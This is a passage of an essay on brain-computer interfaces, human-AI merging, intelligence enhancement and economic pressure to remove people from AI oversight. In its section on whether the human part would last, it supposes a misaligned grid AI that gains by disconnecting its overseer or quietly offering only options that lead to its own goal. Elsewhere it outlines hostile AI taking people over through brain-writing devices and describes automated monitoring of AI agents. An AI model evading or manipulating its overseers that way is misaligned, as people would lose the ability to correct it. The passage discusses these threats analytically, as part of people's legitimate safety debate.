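Here r is a neuron's current firing rate, b is its usual rate and w is the weight the software has learned for it. Suppose two neurons usually fire 20 times a second. The first, with a weight of 0.2, now fires 30 times a second, and the second, with a weight of −0.2, fires 15 times. The cursor moves right at 0.2 × 10 + (−0.2) × (−5) = 3 centimetres a second. Real decoders use many more neurons and usually replace the sum with a neural network. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own publications, reports that the participant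 watches the cursor and adjusts, and after some minutes stops thinking about his hand.

Neuralink also improves its decoders with recordings from everyone in its trials, and had more than 50,000 hours of them by October 2026. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reported that in one experiment the company moved a model from its ninth participant to its second with 99% of the settings unchanged, and the model outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. The ninth participant said that in the new mode the cursor "just glided where I wanted it to go".

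The decoder, though, reads only attempts to move. An implant in the motor cortex can detect that the engineer is trying to push a cursor towards a switch, but not why. She still has to turn her concern for the nursing home into movements or words, as she would with a mouse.

### What a wider channel would gain

Researchers measure a cursor's performance by having a person select highlighted squares from a grid. With N squares, the usual formula is:

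bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong ones) ÷ seconds

On a grid of 33 squares, each net correct selection is worth five bits. A person who made 130 correct selections and ten wrong ones in a minute would score ten bits per second.

Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three participants in a 2017 Stanford study reached 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second. By January 2026 several Neuralink participants had reached the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people achieve with a mouse, and one had exceeded ten in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla Mag collected these Neuralink figures, which all come from the company. In a *Nature Neuroscience* study by a separate research group, BrainGate, two people with paralysis typed at up to 22 words a minute, according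 to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon outside the study, called this among the fastest results for typing from the motor cortex.

Few people have these devices. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by 25 November. That day the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, the late stage meant to produce evidence for a marketing application (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The agency has not approved the implant itself, which remains experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). In 2017 Musk said that healthy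 people might be getting implants within eight to ten years. MIT Technology Review replied at the time that this wouldn't happen, and so far the trials are for people with paralysis or lost speech.

These rates may already be close to what a person can use, though they are small beside those of home internet connections. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that human behaviour carries about ten bits per second, whether people are typing, speaking or playing video games, while the senses take in roughly a billion. English text carries about one bit per character, because a reader can often guess the next letter, so a fast typist at 120 words a minute produces about ten bits per second. Neuralink's 40 words a minute therefore carries between three and four. Zheng and Meister concluded that the brain is the bottleneck and that Musk could do as well with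 a telephone as with an implant.

Paradromics, which makes a rival implant, denies that ten bits per second captures everything that matters. A speaker coordinates over 100 muscles while searching a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and watching the listener's reactions. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point has some merit. A transcript leaves out hesitation and tone, and both can reveal what a person cares about. Paradromics also reports that its device passed 200 bits per second, with a delay of 56 milliseconds, in a test of how much an implant could pick up about the tones a sheep was hearing. The result shows that electrodes need not be the limit, but it doesn't show that anyone can make decisions at 200 bits per second, and Paradromics cautions that it may not carry over directly to other uses.

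For someone like Arbaugh, going from almost no output to an ordinary rate is an enormous gain. For a healthy person, a wider channel would mainly save the time that fingers take to move and carry reactions that people don't normally express. A reader of Long's piece suggested that a BCI might score a joke separately for how funny, gross and embarrassing it seemed, which few people could do by introspection. Such scores would be useful for training an AI system, but they would record reactions rather than decisions, and much of the extra bandwidth would carry things the person had not chosen to send.

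The time saving is also smaller than it sounds. If the grid engineer takes 20 seconds to judge whether to cut off a district and two seconds to enter the order, a BCI that sent the order instantly would reduce the total from 22 seconds to 20. Buterin's figure of milliseconds is for the connection alone, and most of the delay comes while the engineer is still deciding.

At ten bits per second, she can choose one of 1,024 prepared options every second. This could give her a great deal of power or very little, depending on who prepares the options.

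### When AI completes the signal

An experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles shows how much AI can help people control devices with a weak brain signal. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested three healthy people and one person with paralysis. Participants wore a cap of electrodes, which requires no surgery but gives noisier signals than an implant. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions. An AI copilot inferred what the person was trying to do and helped complete the movement, using a camera to locate the blocks. With the copilot, the participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. He finished the block task in about six and a half minutes with the copilot,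 but couldn't finish it without.

Here the copilot clearly increased the person's influence, because it helped him put blocks where he wanted them. But the experimenters had assigned the targets, so everyone knew what he wanted. If he had grown bored and tried to knock a block off the table, a copilot trained to place blocks might have treated this as noise and corrected it.

A simple form of shared control shows why:

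movement = (1 − a) × person's command + a × AI's command

If a is 0.7 and the person pushes left while the AI pushes right, both at full speed, the arm moves right at 40% of full speed. The person would feel resistance. If both push the same way, the person can't tell how much of the movement is their own. A higher value of a helps more when the AI has guessed correctly, but leaves the person with less control when it hasn't.

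Speech decoders face the same problem with words. Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, decoded a woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute. The decoder got 9.1% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8% with one of 125,000. It first estimated which speech sounds she was attempting, then used a language model to find a likely sentence. In effect, such a decoder multiplies how well a sentence fits the brain signal by how common the sentence is:

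probability of the sentence, given the signal ∝ probability of the signal, given the sentence × probability of the sentence

Suppose a patient tries to say "I'd rather die at home". The signal favours "die" over "dine" by two to one, but the language model assigns "I'd rather dine at home" five times the probability. The combined odds are five to two for "dine", so the decoder prints that. A noisier signal makes the result depend more on what people usually say. The language model corrects far more errors than it causes, and a patient who sees the sentence can reject it. But the mistakes fall mostly on unusual wishes, which a listener is least able to guess.

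OpenAI expects high-bandwidth interfaces to benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" and work reliably with "limited and noisy signals". This makes good technical sense for a company that wants to avoid electrodes in the brain, but it also means that the AI would supply more of the message. A faster interface of this kind could transmit a well-formed plan within a second of the engineer's first vague inclination, and she might recognise it as what she had meant even though she hadn't meant anything so definite.

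### Devices that change the brain

A device that only reads the brain is enough to control a cursor, but according to Long, enhancement and merging would need devices that also write to it. niplav thinks writing to the brain would make it easier for a hostile AI system to take a person over. People have some defences against speech because they evolved among others who tried to persuade them, but they have no such history with direct stimulation of their neurons. niplav also doubts that restricting a device to one region would contain the danger, because the brain doesn't divide neatly into modules.

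No AI system has done this to anyone, but deep brain stimulation gives some idea of what writing to the brain can do. Surgeons treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease by placing electrodes deep in the brain, and a stimulator sends electrical pulses through them. Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a strong liking for the singer Johnny Cash after his stimulator was turned on. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Neither he nor his doctors had chosen the new taste, but he enjoyed the music while the taste lasted.

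Other patients have been less comfortable. Klein and colleagues (2016) interviewed people who had received stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. One man wondered whether things he said to others came from the device, his depression or himself, and he was no longer sure who he was. Patients may also behave differently because they feel better as their symptoms ease, which makes the cause of a change hard to identify. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, argued that ethicists had written far more about changed personalities than the clinical evidence supported. These cases show that stimulation can alter a preference or unsettle a person's sense of agency, but not how often it does.

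Even a device that only gives advice can become part of how a person sees herself. Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy whose implants had warned them of coming seizures. One patient felt that the device took control away. Another came to regard it as part of her. She later had to have it removed because the manufacturer had run out of money, and she felt that she had lost part of herself. Musk hopes that people with a tertiary layer would no longer be at the mercy of AI, but they might become dependent on whoever maintained the layer.

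The obvious precaution is to build devices that only read brain activity. niplav accepts that this would prevent direct takeover, but an AI system could still influence the person through a screen, as it can in ordinary conversation, and it would now have data on how their brain responded. Reading could also reduce privacy. Kunz and colleagues (2025) found that implants in the motor cortex could pick up sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. They also tested a lock that kept the decoder off until the participant thought of an unusual phrase, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. This suggests that designers can give people control over what they send, but a person who agreed to a continuous merge would have to keep the decoder on.

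A contributor to the discussion *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* raised the general objection that giving an unaligned AI system access to one's neural state is bad. Buterin proposes open-source development, which would let outsiders check the software for known weaknesses and spare users from depending on one company. It would help less if the danger came from a model whose behaviour nobody could predict from its code.

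### Whether the human part would last

Even a safe BCI might soon be too slow. niplav argues that it offers an advantage by a constant factor. If a BCI makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage is gone once the AI is twice as capable. Suppose the capability that matters doubles every six months. A BCI that made supervision k times as effective would buy 6 × log₂(k) months:

| Improvement in supervision | Time before AI cancels it |
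|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 10 times | About 20 months |
| 1,000 times | About 5 years |

Musk hopes to increase bandwidth by orders of magnitude, but if Zheng and Meister are right, a person with an implant would still decide at about ten bits per second. Sumner's agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. If each line had 30 characters and each character carried only half a bit, they produced 325 bits per second. That is more than 30 times as much as he could have specified, and an implant wouldn't have narrowed that gap much.

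Twenty months could still be valuable at the right time, for example if alignment researchers needed one more year to solve a problem. To gain an advantage, they would have to get the devices before the people building more capable AI, or at least make better use of them. niplav sees no particular reason to expect this, since a BCI would speed up both kinds of research.

A supervisor doesn't have to be as fast as what she supervises, either. The grid engineer could leave millions of small adjustments to the AI system and decide only which districts lose power first. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but it applies equally to a supervisor using a keyboard. niplav points out that a person typing can likely perform every operation that a person with a BCI can, including giving feedback and inspecting a model. A faster form of interaction probably won't make AI aligned if no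 existing form does.

A misaligned system would also have a reason to get rid of its human part. Suppose the grid system has learned to minimise the complaints it receives, and finds that it can do so by cutting off power to districts whose residents rarely complain. The engineer would override this. Her override would keep the system from fully achieving its goal, so a sufficiently capable system would try to make it ineffective. It might disconnect her or, less conspicuously, offer her only options that lead to the same result. An aligned system would have no such reason, but then she wouldn't need the merge to make it safe. On this argument, merging helps only with systems that already tolerate human correction.

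Musk's comparison with the limbic system suggests a reply. The cortex is the more intelligent part of the brain, yet it hasn't removed the limbic system, and people use much of their intelligence to satisfy their urges. A digital layer might serve the cortex in the same way. niplav considers this analogy "leaky", because the parts of a brain aren't separate optimisers with different goals. The cortex and limbic system also evolved in one body, where neither could have survived without the other. A company would train the digital layer outside the body, and the layer could run without a brain.

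The proposal in which people do the long-term planning is stronger. If no part of the AI system made plans for the distant future, no part would scheme to remove the engineer. But developers would have to leave out the planning ability deliberately, and a rival who included it would have a system that never had to wait for a person. niplav expects the human part to become the bottleneck once AI exceeds human ability at most of the task. The merge would then survive only where people had reached a political agreement to accept slower systems.

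Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, objects to the whole approach in *Human Compatible* (2019). If people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, he suspects that they have made a mistake somewhere. His objection doesn't show that merging would fail, but it raises the question of consent. Musk says that the extension would be available to everyone who wants one, but he also says that those left behind might be like house cats, so the choice wouldn't be very free. Altman would answer that superhuman AI is coming anyway, and Buterin would say that preventing it would take a world government powerful enough to watch every small group with computers. The merge looks attractive mainly to people who have given up on stopping or slowing AI, and their reasons for accepting surgery are much weaker than those of a patient with paralysis.

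### Whether the AI's thought is one's own

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person would survive a complete merge with AI. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that nobody knows whether a chip can support consciousness, or how much of a brain an engineer can replace before the original person is gone. Someone who replaced her brain piece by piece might end her own life and leave a successor with her memories. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the same objection about the species, arguing that the outcome Altman considers good would amount to human extinction. Altman's essay does allow for a future in which people only start digital intelligence running and then fade away, but he contrasts this with a successful merge.

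These objections apply most strongly to replacing brain tissue. An AI system that someone reaches through an implant leaves her brain in place and may even extend her mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that parts of a person's mind can lie outside the skull. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Urban takes a similar view of cyborgs. He says that what matters is their capabilities, "not from which side of the skull those capabilities are generated" (quoted in organism.earth's *Tim Urban*).

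Clark and Chalmers didn't count everything a person can look up. They noted four features of Otto's notebook:

- He has it with him constantly and rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what it says automatically.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

They were unsure whether the fourth condition was necessary, but it matters most for the merge. Notes that a BCI stored and recalled when the engineer needed them would meet all four conditions, while a new plan from her AI system would meet only the first three. The plan could always be available, arrive without effort and feel so much like her own idea that she accepted it at once, even though she had never considered it before.

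The third condition is harmless for Otto because he wrote the notebook himself. But a person who meets it with an AI system has stopped checking the system's output. Musk's test of a good merge is that the person says "I got it" and not "my AI got it", but a hostile system would aim to produce the same feeling to get her to accept its plans. The feeling that a thought is her own is therefore poor evidence that it serves her values.

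Her agreement would be better evidence if it held after she examined the plan away from the device. She might disconnect for a day, read the order in which districts would lose power, and ask why the nursing home had its place in that order. If she could explain the order and was willing to defend it, the plan would have become hers, much as a colleague's advice can. But this review takes hours, and the case for a BCI was that people need to act faster than that.

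## The case for enhancing people before building smarter AI

If a person needs hours to judge an AI system's plan, another response is to make people better at judging before anyone builds a system that outthinks them. Advocates point out that people already have human values, whereas developers would have to put those values into an AI system.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the idea as one way of selecting a powerful mind's motivations. Developers could write down a system's goals, limit it to modest ambitions, or give it a procedure for working out what people would want on reflection. Each of these requires them to specify something that they might get wrong. Bostrom's remaining method, augmentation, starts with a mind whose motivations are already acceptable and makes that mind more intelligent. (This is narrower than Engelbart's augmentation, which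 included better tools.)

A transplant surgeon knows that she must not let one patient die so that his organs can save five others, even if she has never heard anyone state the rule. An AI system that allocated organs would have to learn that rule somehow. If the surgeon became far more intelligent and kept her values, she would still know it. Bostrom saw that enhancing people doesn't help with AI that developers build from scratch, and that enhancement might corrupt the motivations that made the mind a good starting point.

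Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), support enhancement because smarter people might work out how to align AI, not because they might keep up with it. In the book's online supplement, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* calls trying to keep up "doomed". *Why would making humans smarter help?* says that the alignment problem is probably solvable, but that if people today believed they had solved it, their belief wouldn't be good evidence that they had, because they aren't intelligent enough.

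In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt online) wants there to be many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above average. That is equivalent to an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Benson-Tilsen's reason is that aligning AI probably requires solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available.

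### What each route could deliver

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already choose between embryos with the help of genetic scores, which add up the small effects of many gene variants. A standard approximation for the gain in IQ is:

expected gain = 15 × m × √(v ÷ 2)

Here v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and m is how far the best embryo's score is above the average, in standard deviations. The formula halves v because siblings differ less than strangers do. With ten embryos, m is about 1.54. tsvibt cites a score that explains 12% of the variation, which gives a gain of nearly six points. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with an earlier score. Scores also usually predict differences between siblings less well than the formula assumes.

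Larger gains would require several rounds of selection in the laboratory, or direct editing, before a child is conceived. tsvibt calculates that ten standard deviations of selection on the score would raise intelligence by at least a third as many standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points. That is less than half of the target, so stronger selection, better scores or unusually intelligent parents would have to make up the rest. The estimate also assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond the measured range. The main technical obstacle is giving the chosen cell the right chemical marks, which control gene activity, so that a healthy child can develop from it.

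Editing the genes in an adult's brain would avoid waiting for a child to grow up, but many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by then, and many cells would not receive the edits. tsvibt's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two or three standard deviations. Another idea is to add connections between distant parts of one brain, or between two people's brains. Implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections when tsvibt wrote, and a major effect would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded. A surgeon might instead transplant 100 million or more new neurons, if researchers could grow good ones and get the brain to use them. tsvibt dismisses existing drugs and brain training as too weak to matter.

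Whole-brain emulation would copy a mind into a computer. Researchers would work out how neurons behave, scan a brain, simulate it and then improve the simulation. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

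Simulations can be larger because they needn't copy any particular animal. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. They built it from general data about mouse brains, so it wouldn't have any one mouse's memories or habits. An emulation also needs more than wiring. According to tsvibt, thinking depends on processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and nobody knows much about them.

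### Whether human values would survive

The argument that enhanced minds will have human values because they come from humans is most convincing for genetic selection, which combines variants that people already carry in a child who grows up among other people. It is least convincing for emulation, because tsvibt points out that the structures beneath the cortex are especially important for values and also more varied, which makes them harder to model. A team might get the emulated cortex to solve problems and fill in the rest with whatever seemed to work, which could produce a mind that reasons like a person but has goals no person has.

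*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* (2026) defends enhancing people first, even to the point of superintelligence. It describes an implant that runs software as part of the person's own thinking, but most of its argument also applies to other kinds of enhancement. Training produces AI systems whose workings people can't follow, and people much less capable than those systems then have to evaluate them. A person, however, has some access to her own mind. A surgeon, for example, could notice that she had become impatient with frightened patients, ask why, and try to change. If enhancement improved her introspection as well as her intelligence, her ability to correct herself would grow with her ability to do harm. The essay therefore proposes that the software frequently convert its results back into ordinary brain activity, where she could still notice them.

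Some changes would also disable the person before she became dangerous. In the essay's example, a woman neglected her obligations because she kept pressing a button that stimulated her brain through an electrode. Other changes, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders, would leave the person's abilities intact, and the essay offers no reliable way to predict all such changes.

Introspection may also be a poor guide to what needs correcting. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered. Greater intelligence might help people notice such mistakes, or just help them invent better explanations.

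Even with perfect self-knowledge, enhanced people could reason their way to values that others reject. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies Yudkowsky's reasons for distrusting AI to people. One of these reasons is that values which agree in ordinary cases can conflict when someone pursues them to the limit. A doctor who wants as much happiness as possible and a doctor who cares only about preventing suffering would both prescribe painkillers, and might work together for years without serious disagreement. With control over the whole future, the first might fill it with blissful beings and the second might end all life that can suffer.

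Yudkowsky also argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad values, so a mind that resolves its conflicting motives could end up wanting almost anything. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also apply to people, who have conflicting motives too and resolve them in different ways. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks would be nearly worthless. Taken to its conclusion, the reasoning would imply that people should distrust everyone else, and even their own later selves once a book or a love affair had changed them slightly.

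Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many people would create a much better future than an AI system with an arbitrary goal. A reader of his essay objected that the same logic would make ordinary population growth a threat, since new people bring new values. Carlsmith doesn't discuss population growth, but he thinks people with different values can live together partly because they share norms and because checks and balances stop anyone from imposing their values on everyone else. Enhanced people may therefore be safer than AI because they start out human, but any one of them might still be unsafe as a ruler.

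### Who gets enhanced, and who checks them

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* accepts that most people handle new power badly. It proposes choosing candidates with long records of helping others, strong introspection and good reports from friends and relatives, and enhancing several together so that no one develops in isolation. One reader suggested looking for people who had kept promises to their own disadvantage without expecting a reward, because general kindness might come to favour new beings over existing people. But the essay concedes that its plan still means "trusting someone to be Good", since those chosen would carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step to end the danger from AI and give humanity time to reflect on its future.

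tsvibt assumes the opposite in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which is about human intelligence amplification. Anyone who wants enhancement should be able to have it, because restricting it would be unfair and probably unworkable. Open access rules out choosing people by character, but it allows far more of them to check one another. Biological enhancement suits this approach because even a genius has one body and needs other people's cooperation to run a country. An emulation could make thousands of copies of itself, and they would share its blind spots, much as the mayor's AI assistants did. Early biological cohorts might develop some of the same weakness if they kept to themselves and reinforced one another's mistakes.

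tsvibt's essay collects objections to enhancement, many of which tsvibt rejects. One is that it could make people more capable but no wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly had an adult's strength would be dangerous without an adult's self-control. IQ is easy to measure, so genetic selection would probably increase it more reliably than patience, humility or judgement. One commenter pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145 and that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This is weak evidence of poor judgement, since many may have considered the risks and thought them small, but it does suggest that intelligence alone won't direct people to the problem.

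*Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) proposes enhancing so many people that some also turn out to be wise. If one in 100 did, a group of 10,000 would include 100 wise people, but also 9,900 very intelligent people without that judgement, some of whom might build AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) examines this worry, which several people had raised. AI research pays well, gives quick feedback and lets many people work in parallel, whereas alignment research offers less of all three. Raising intelligence across the board could therefore speed up AI research more than alignment research.

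Slow change would let parents, teachers and colleagues see how the first enhanced children turned out before many others followed. For emulations, a reader of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposed making small modifications and keeping an earlier version of the mind unchanged to examine the new one and undo mistakes. This would work only while the new version was honest with the old one.

### What the case needs from a delay

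Biological enhancement is safer because it is slow, but that also delays its benefits. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* concedes that genetic enhancement of future children would be almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived within 15 years. It defines AGI as AI that could improve itself and would probably take over soon afterwards.

In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant estimated that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. The children would then need 15 to 20 years to grow up, so they would start contributing between about 2046 and 2056. Another participant guessed that even a gain of 20 or 30 IQ points was about 50 years away, because one lightly modified generation should reach adulthood before anyone tried larger changes. That participant expected AGI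 in five to 20 years.

Developers hope to move faster. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a late-2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they answered before most of the recent progress.

tsvibt doubts the shorter forecasts, arguing that AI systems have mostly copied abilities from human data and that faster coding won't produce the missing ideas. METR's finding that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic weighs against the second point, though higher benchmark scores needn't mean new ideas.

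Enhancement has some value even if there is only a small chance that AGI will take a long time to arrive. The table shows the chance that AGI has still not arrived, assuming a constant chance of arrival each year.

| Yearly chance of AGI | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| 10% | 12% | 4% | 1.5% |

By tsvibt's calculation, the total risk would fall by about five percentage points in the first case and one in the second if enhanced people could end the danger in 40 years instead of 50. These figures assume that the enhanced people succeed and that enhancement doesn't make AGI arrive sooner.

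A deliberate pause in AI development would improve the odds much more. *New cause area* (2026) gives a pause the highest priority but argues that people also need a way out of the danger before the pause ends. On this view, the purpose of the pause is to allow time for enhancement, and achieving enhancement a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

That pause would have to last for decades, including the years the enhanced people needed for their work. It would have to cover small-scale research as well as large training runs. Inspectors can find a data centre by its demand for power and chips, but they would struggle to find someone developing a new theory of intelligence on a home computer, and very intelligent people might be especially good at developing one. The pause would also have to restrict some enhancement research, because a partly successful brain emulation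 could be a major advance towards AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that AI researchers could exploit a partial understanding of how brains store information before biologists had completed it.

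## The case that people will not stay in the loop

A pause lasting decades would have to hold even though every participating company and state could gain by breaking it. Those who doubt that it would hold often expect the same pressure to push people out of their work with AI. Having a person check the work and make decisions is slower and more expensive, so organisations that keep people in this role may fall behind those that don't. People could lose their influence this way even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

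### Cyborg periods

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2023) described three periods that a field of work might pass through. In the human period, people outperform AI. In the cyborg period, human-AI teams outperform both people alone and AI alone. In the AI period, AI outperforms people, and adding a person to it makes almost no difference. Fields move between periods at different times, and some may skip the cyborg period or never reach the AI period. Chess is the usual example of a field that has reached the AI period, though people still argue about whether a human partner adds anything to a chess engine.

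A person can make a human-AI team worse if she can't reliably tell when to overrule the AI, even though she is always free to accept its suggestion. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and she would do better on ten of them. If she corrects all ten but also wrongly overrules 1% of the others, she improves ten decisions and spoils about 100.

Kulveit also proposed a test based on how a client with $1,000 for a project should divide it between people and AI. For practical purposes, the cyborg period is over once the client would get a better result by spending the person's fee on more computing, which can happen while the person is still some help. Kulveit was unsure how to classify people who only tell the AI what they want. This matters a great deal for human values, because a field could enter the AI period as measured by performance while people still chose its goals.

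Even a short cyborg period could matter a great deal, depending on which field reaches it first. If AI became good at helping states negotiate before it became good at AI research, human-AI teams could work out limits on AI before its development sped up. If AI research came first, diplomats would negotiate at human speed about systems that changed between meetings. Kulveit and colleagues therefore recommended that people practise working in such teams early, in the fields where automation is furthest along.

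Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that software engineers and AI were in a "centaur phase" that might be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. He compared it to chess, where 15 to 20 years ago a person checking a program's moves could beat either a person or a program alone. Anthropic sells such AI, which is a reason for caution about his forecast, but he also sees more of its use in software than most people do.

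Amodei's interview that month with Ross Douthat of the New York Times includes a small example of people stepping back. In the passages quoted in *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026), he explains that Anthropic trains Claude on a document of about 75 pages that sets out how it should behave. Claude, or another copy of it, then evaluates whether its behaviour matched the document, so the model does much of the judging against a standard that people wrote.

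### The person as a bottleneck

Companies would have little reason to drop people if keeping them cost almost nothing. Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers with several processors, shows why the cost grows as AI gets faster. Let h be the share of a job's original time that needs a person, and k the factor by which AI speeds up the rest:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

Suppose an insurance company used to take 100 hours to design a new policy, and its managers needed ten of those hours to make decisions. AI now does the other 90 hours of work 20 times as fast, in 4.5 hours. The whole job takes 14.5 hours, so it is about 6.9 times as fast. If AI also made the managers' decisions 20 times as fast, the whole job would be 20 times as fast. The managers' decisions used to take up 10% of the time and now take up 69%, so anyone who wants to save more time will look at those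 decisions first.

| Share of the time that needs a person | Speed-up if AI is 20 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 100 |
| None | 20 | No limit |

The company would gain slightly more by halving the managers' share than by making its AI infinitely fast.

The formula assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. If the managers had several policies under way, they could decide on one while AI worked on another, and the company would mainly have to pay for more managers instead of losing time. The formula also counts the managers' ten hours only as lost time, though a good decision in the first hour could save the company from designing a policy that nobody should buy.

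Anthropic has reported running into this limit. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic sketched in the same announcement. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. In the third, AI improves itself without people. Anthropic believes it is on the second path. Even there, people would have given up nearly all decisions except the most general ones, because 100 people doing the work of 10,000 can supply at most 1% of the working time it originally took.

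Anthropic now publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

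Most supervision at this scale is automatic too. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. One monitoring system checked every action before it took effect, and a second flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of those flagged each week were sent to people.

These figures come from Anthropic, which built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier self-assessment, Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample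 size and how the questions were framed. The rise in the index is probably real, since METR also attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI after a later visit to the company, but the exact share is less reliable.

Anthropic's research had not sped up in proportion. In August the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If AI did its part 20 times as fast, a total speed-up below two would mean that everything else took at least 47% of the original time. Not all of that is necessarily human work, because experiments also have to wait for computing power, but it suggests that Anthropic could gain a great deal by needing people less.

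A bottleneck can also make people more valuable. Fortune (2026) reported that in May Amodei cited Amdahl's law and Jevons' paradox as reasons to think the economy would adapt. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist, noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. Likewise, if AI made each lawyer ten times as productive, legal advice might become so cheap that people wanted more than ten times as much of it, and firms would hire more lawyers. But once new cases need none of a lawyer's time, demand can grow without firms hiring more lawyers.

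### From slower work to a smaller share of the market

Suppose that some insurers let AI agents settle claims alone, while others have a person approve each one. The first group starts with 1% of the market and the second with 99%. If the second group grows by 10% a year and the first by a higher rate g, they draw level after this many years:

years = ln(99) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ 1.1)

| Yearly growth of insurers without human approval | Years until they draw level |
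|---|---|
| 11% | About 508 |
| 30% | About 27 and a half |
| 100% | Just under 8 |

The disadvantage of keeping a person in the loop therefore has to be large to change an industry within a working life. The outcome depends mostly on how much a person slows a company down, and Amdahl's law implies that this slowdown will increase as AI improves.

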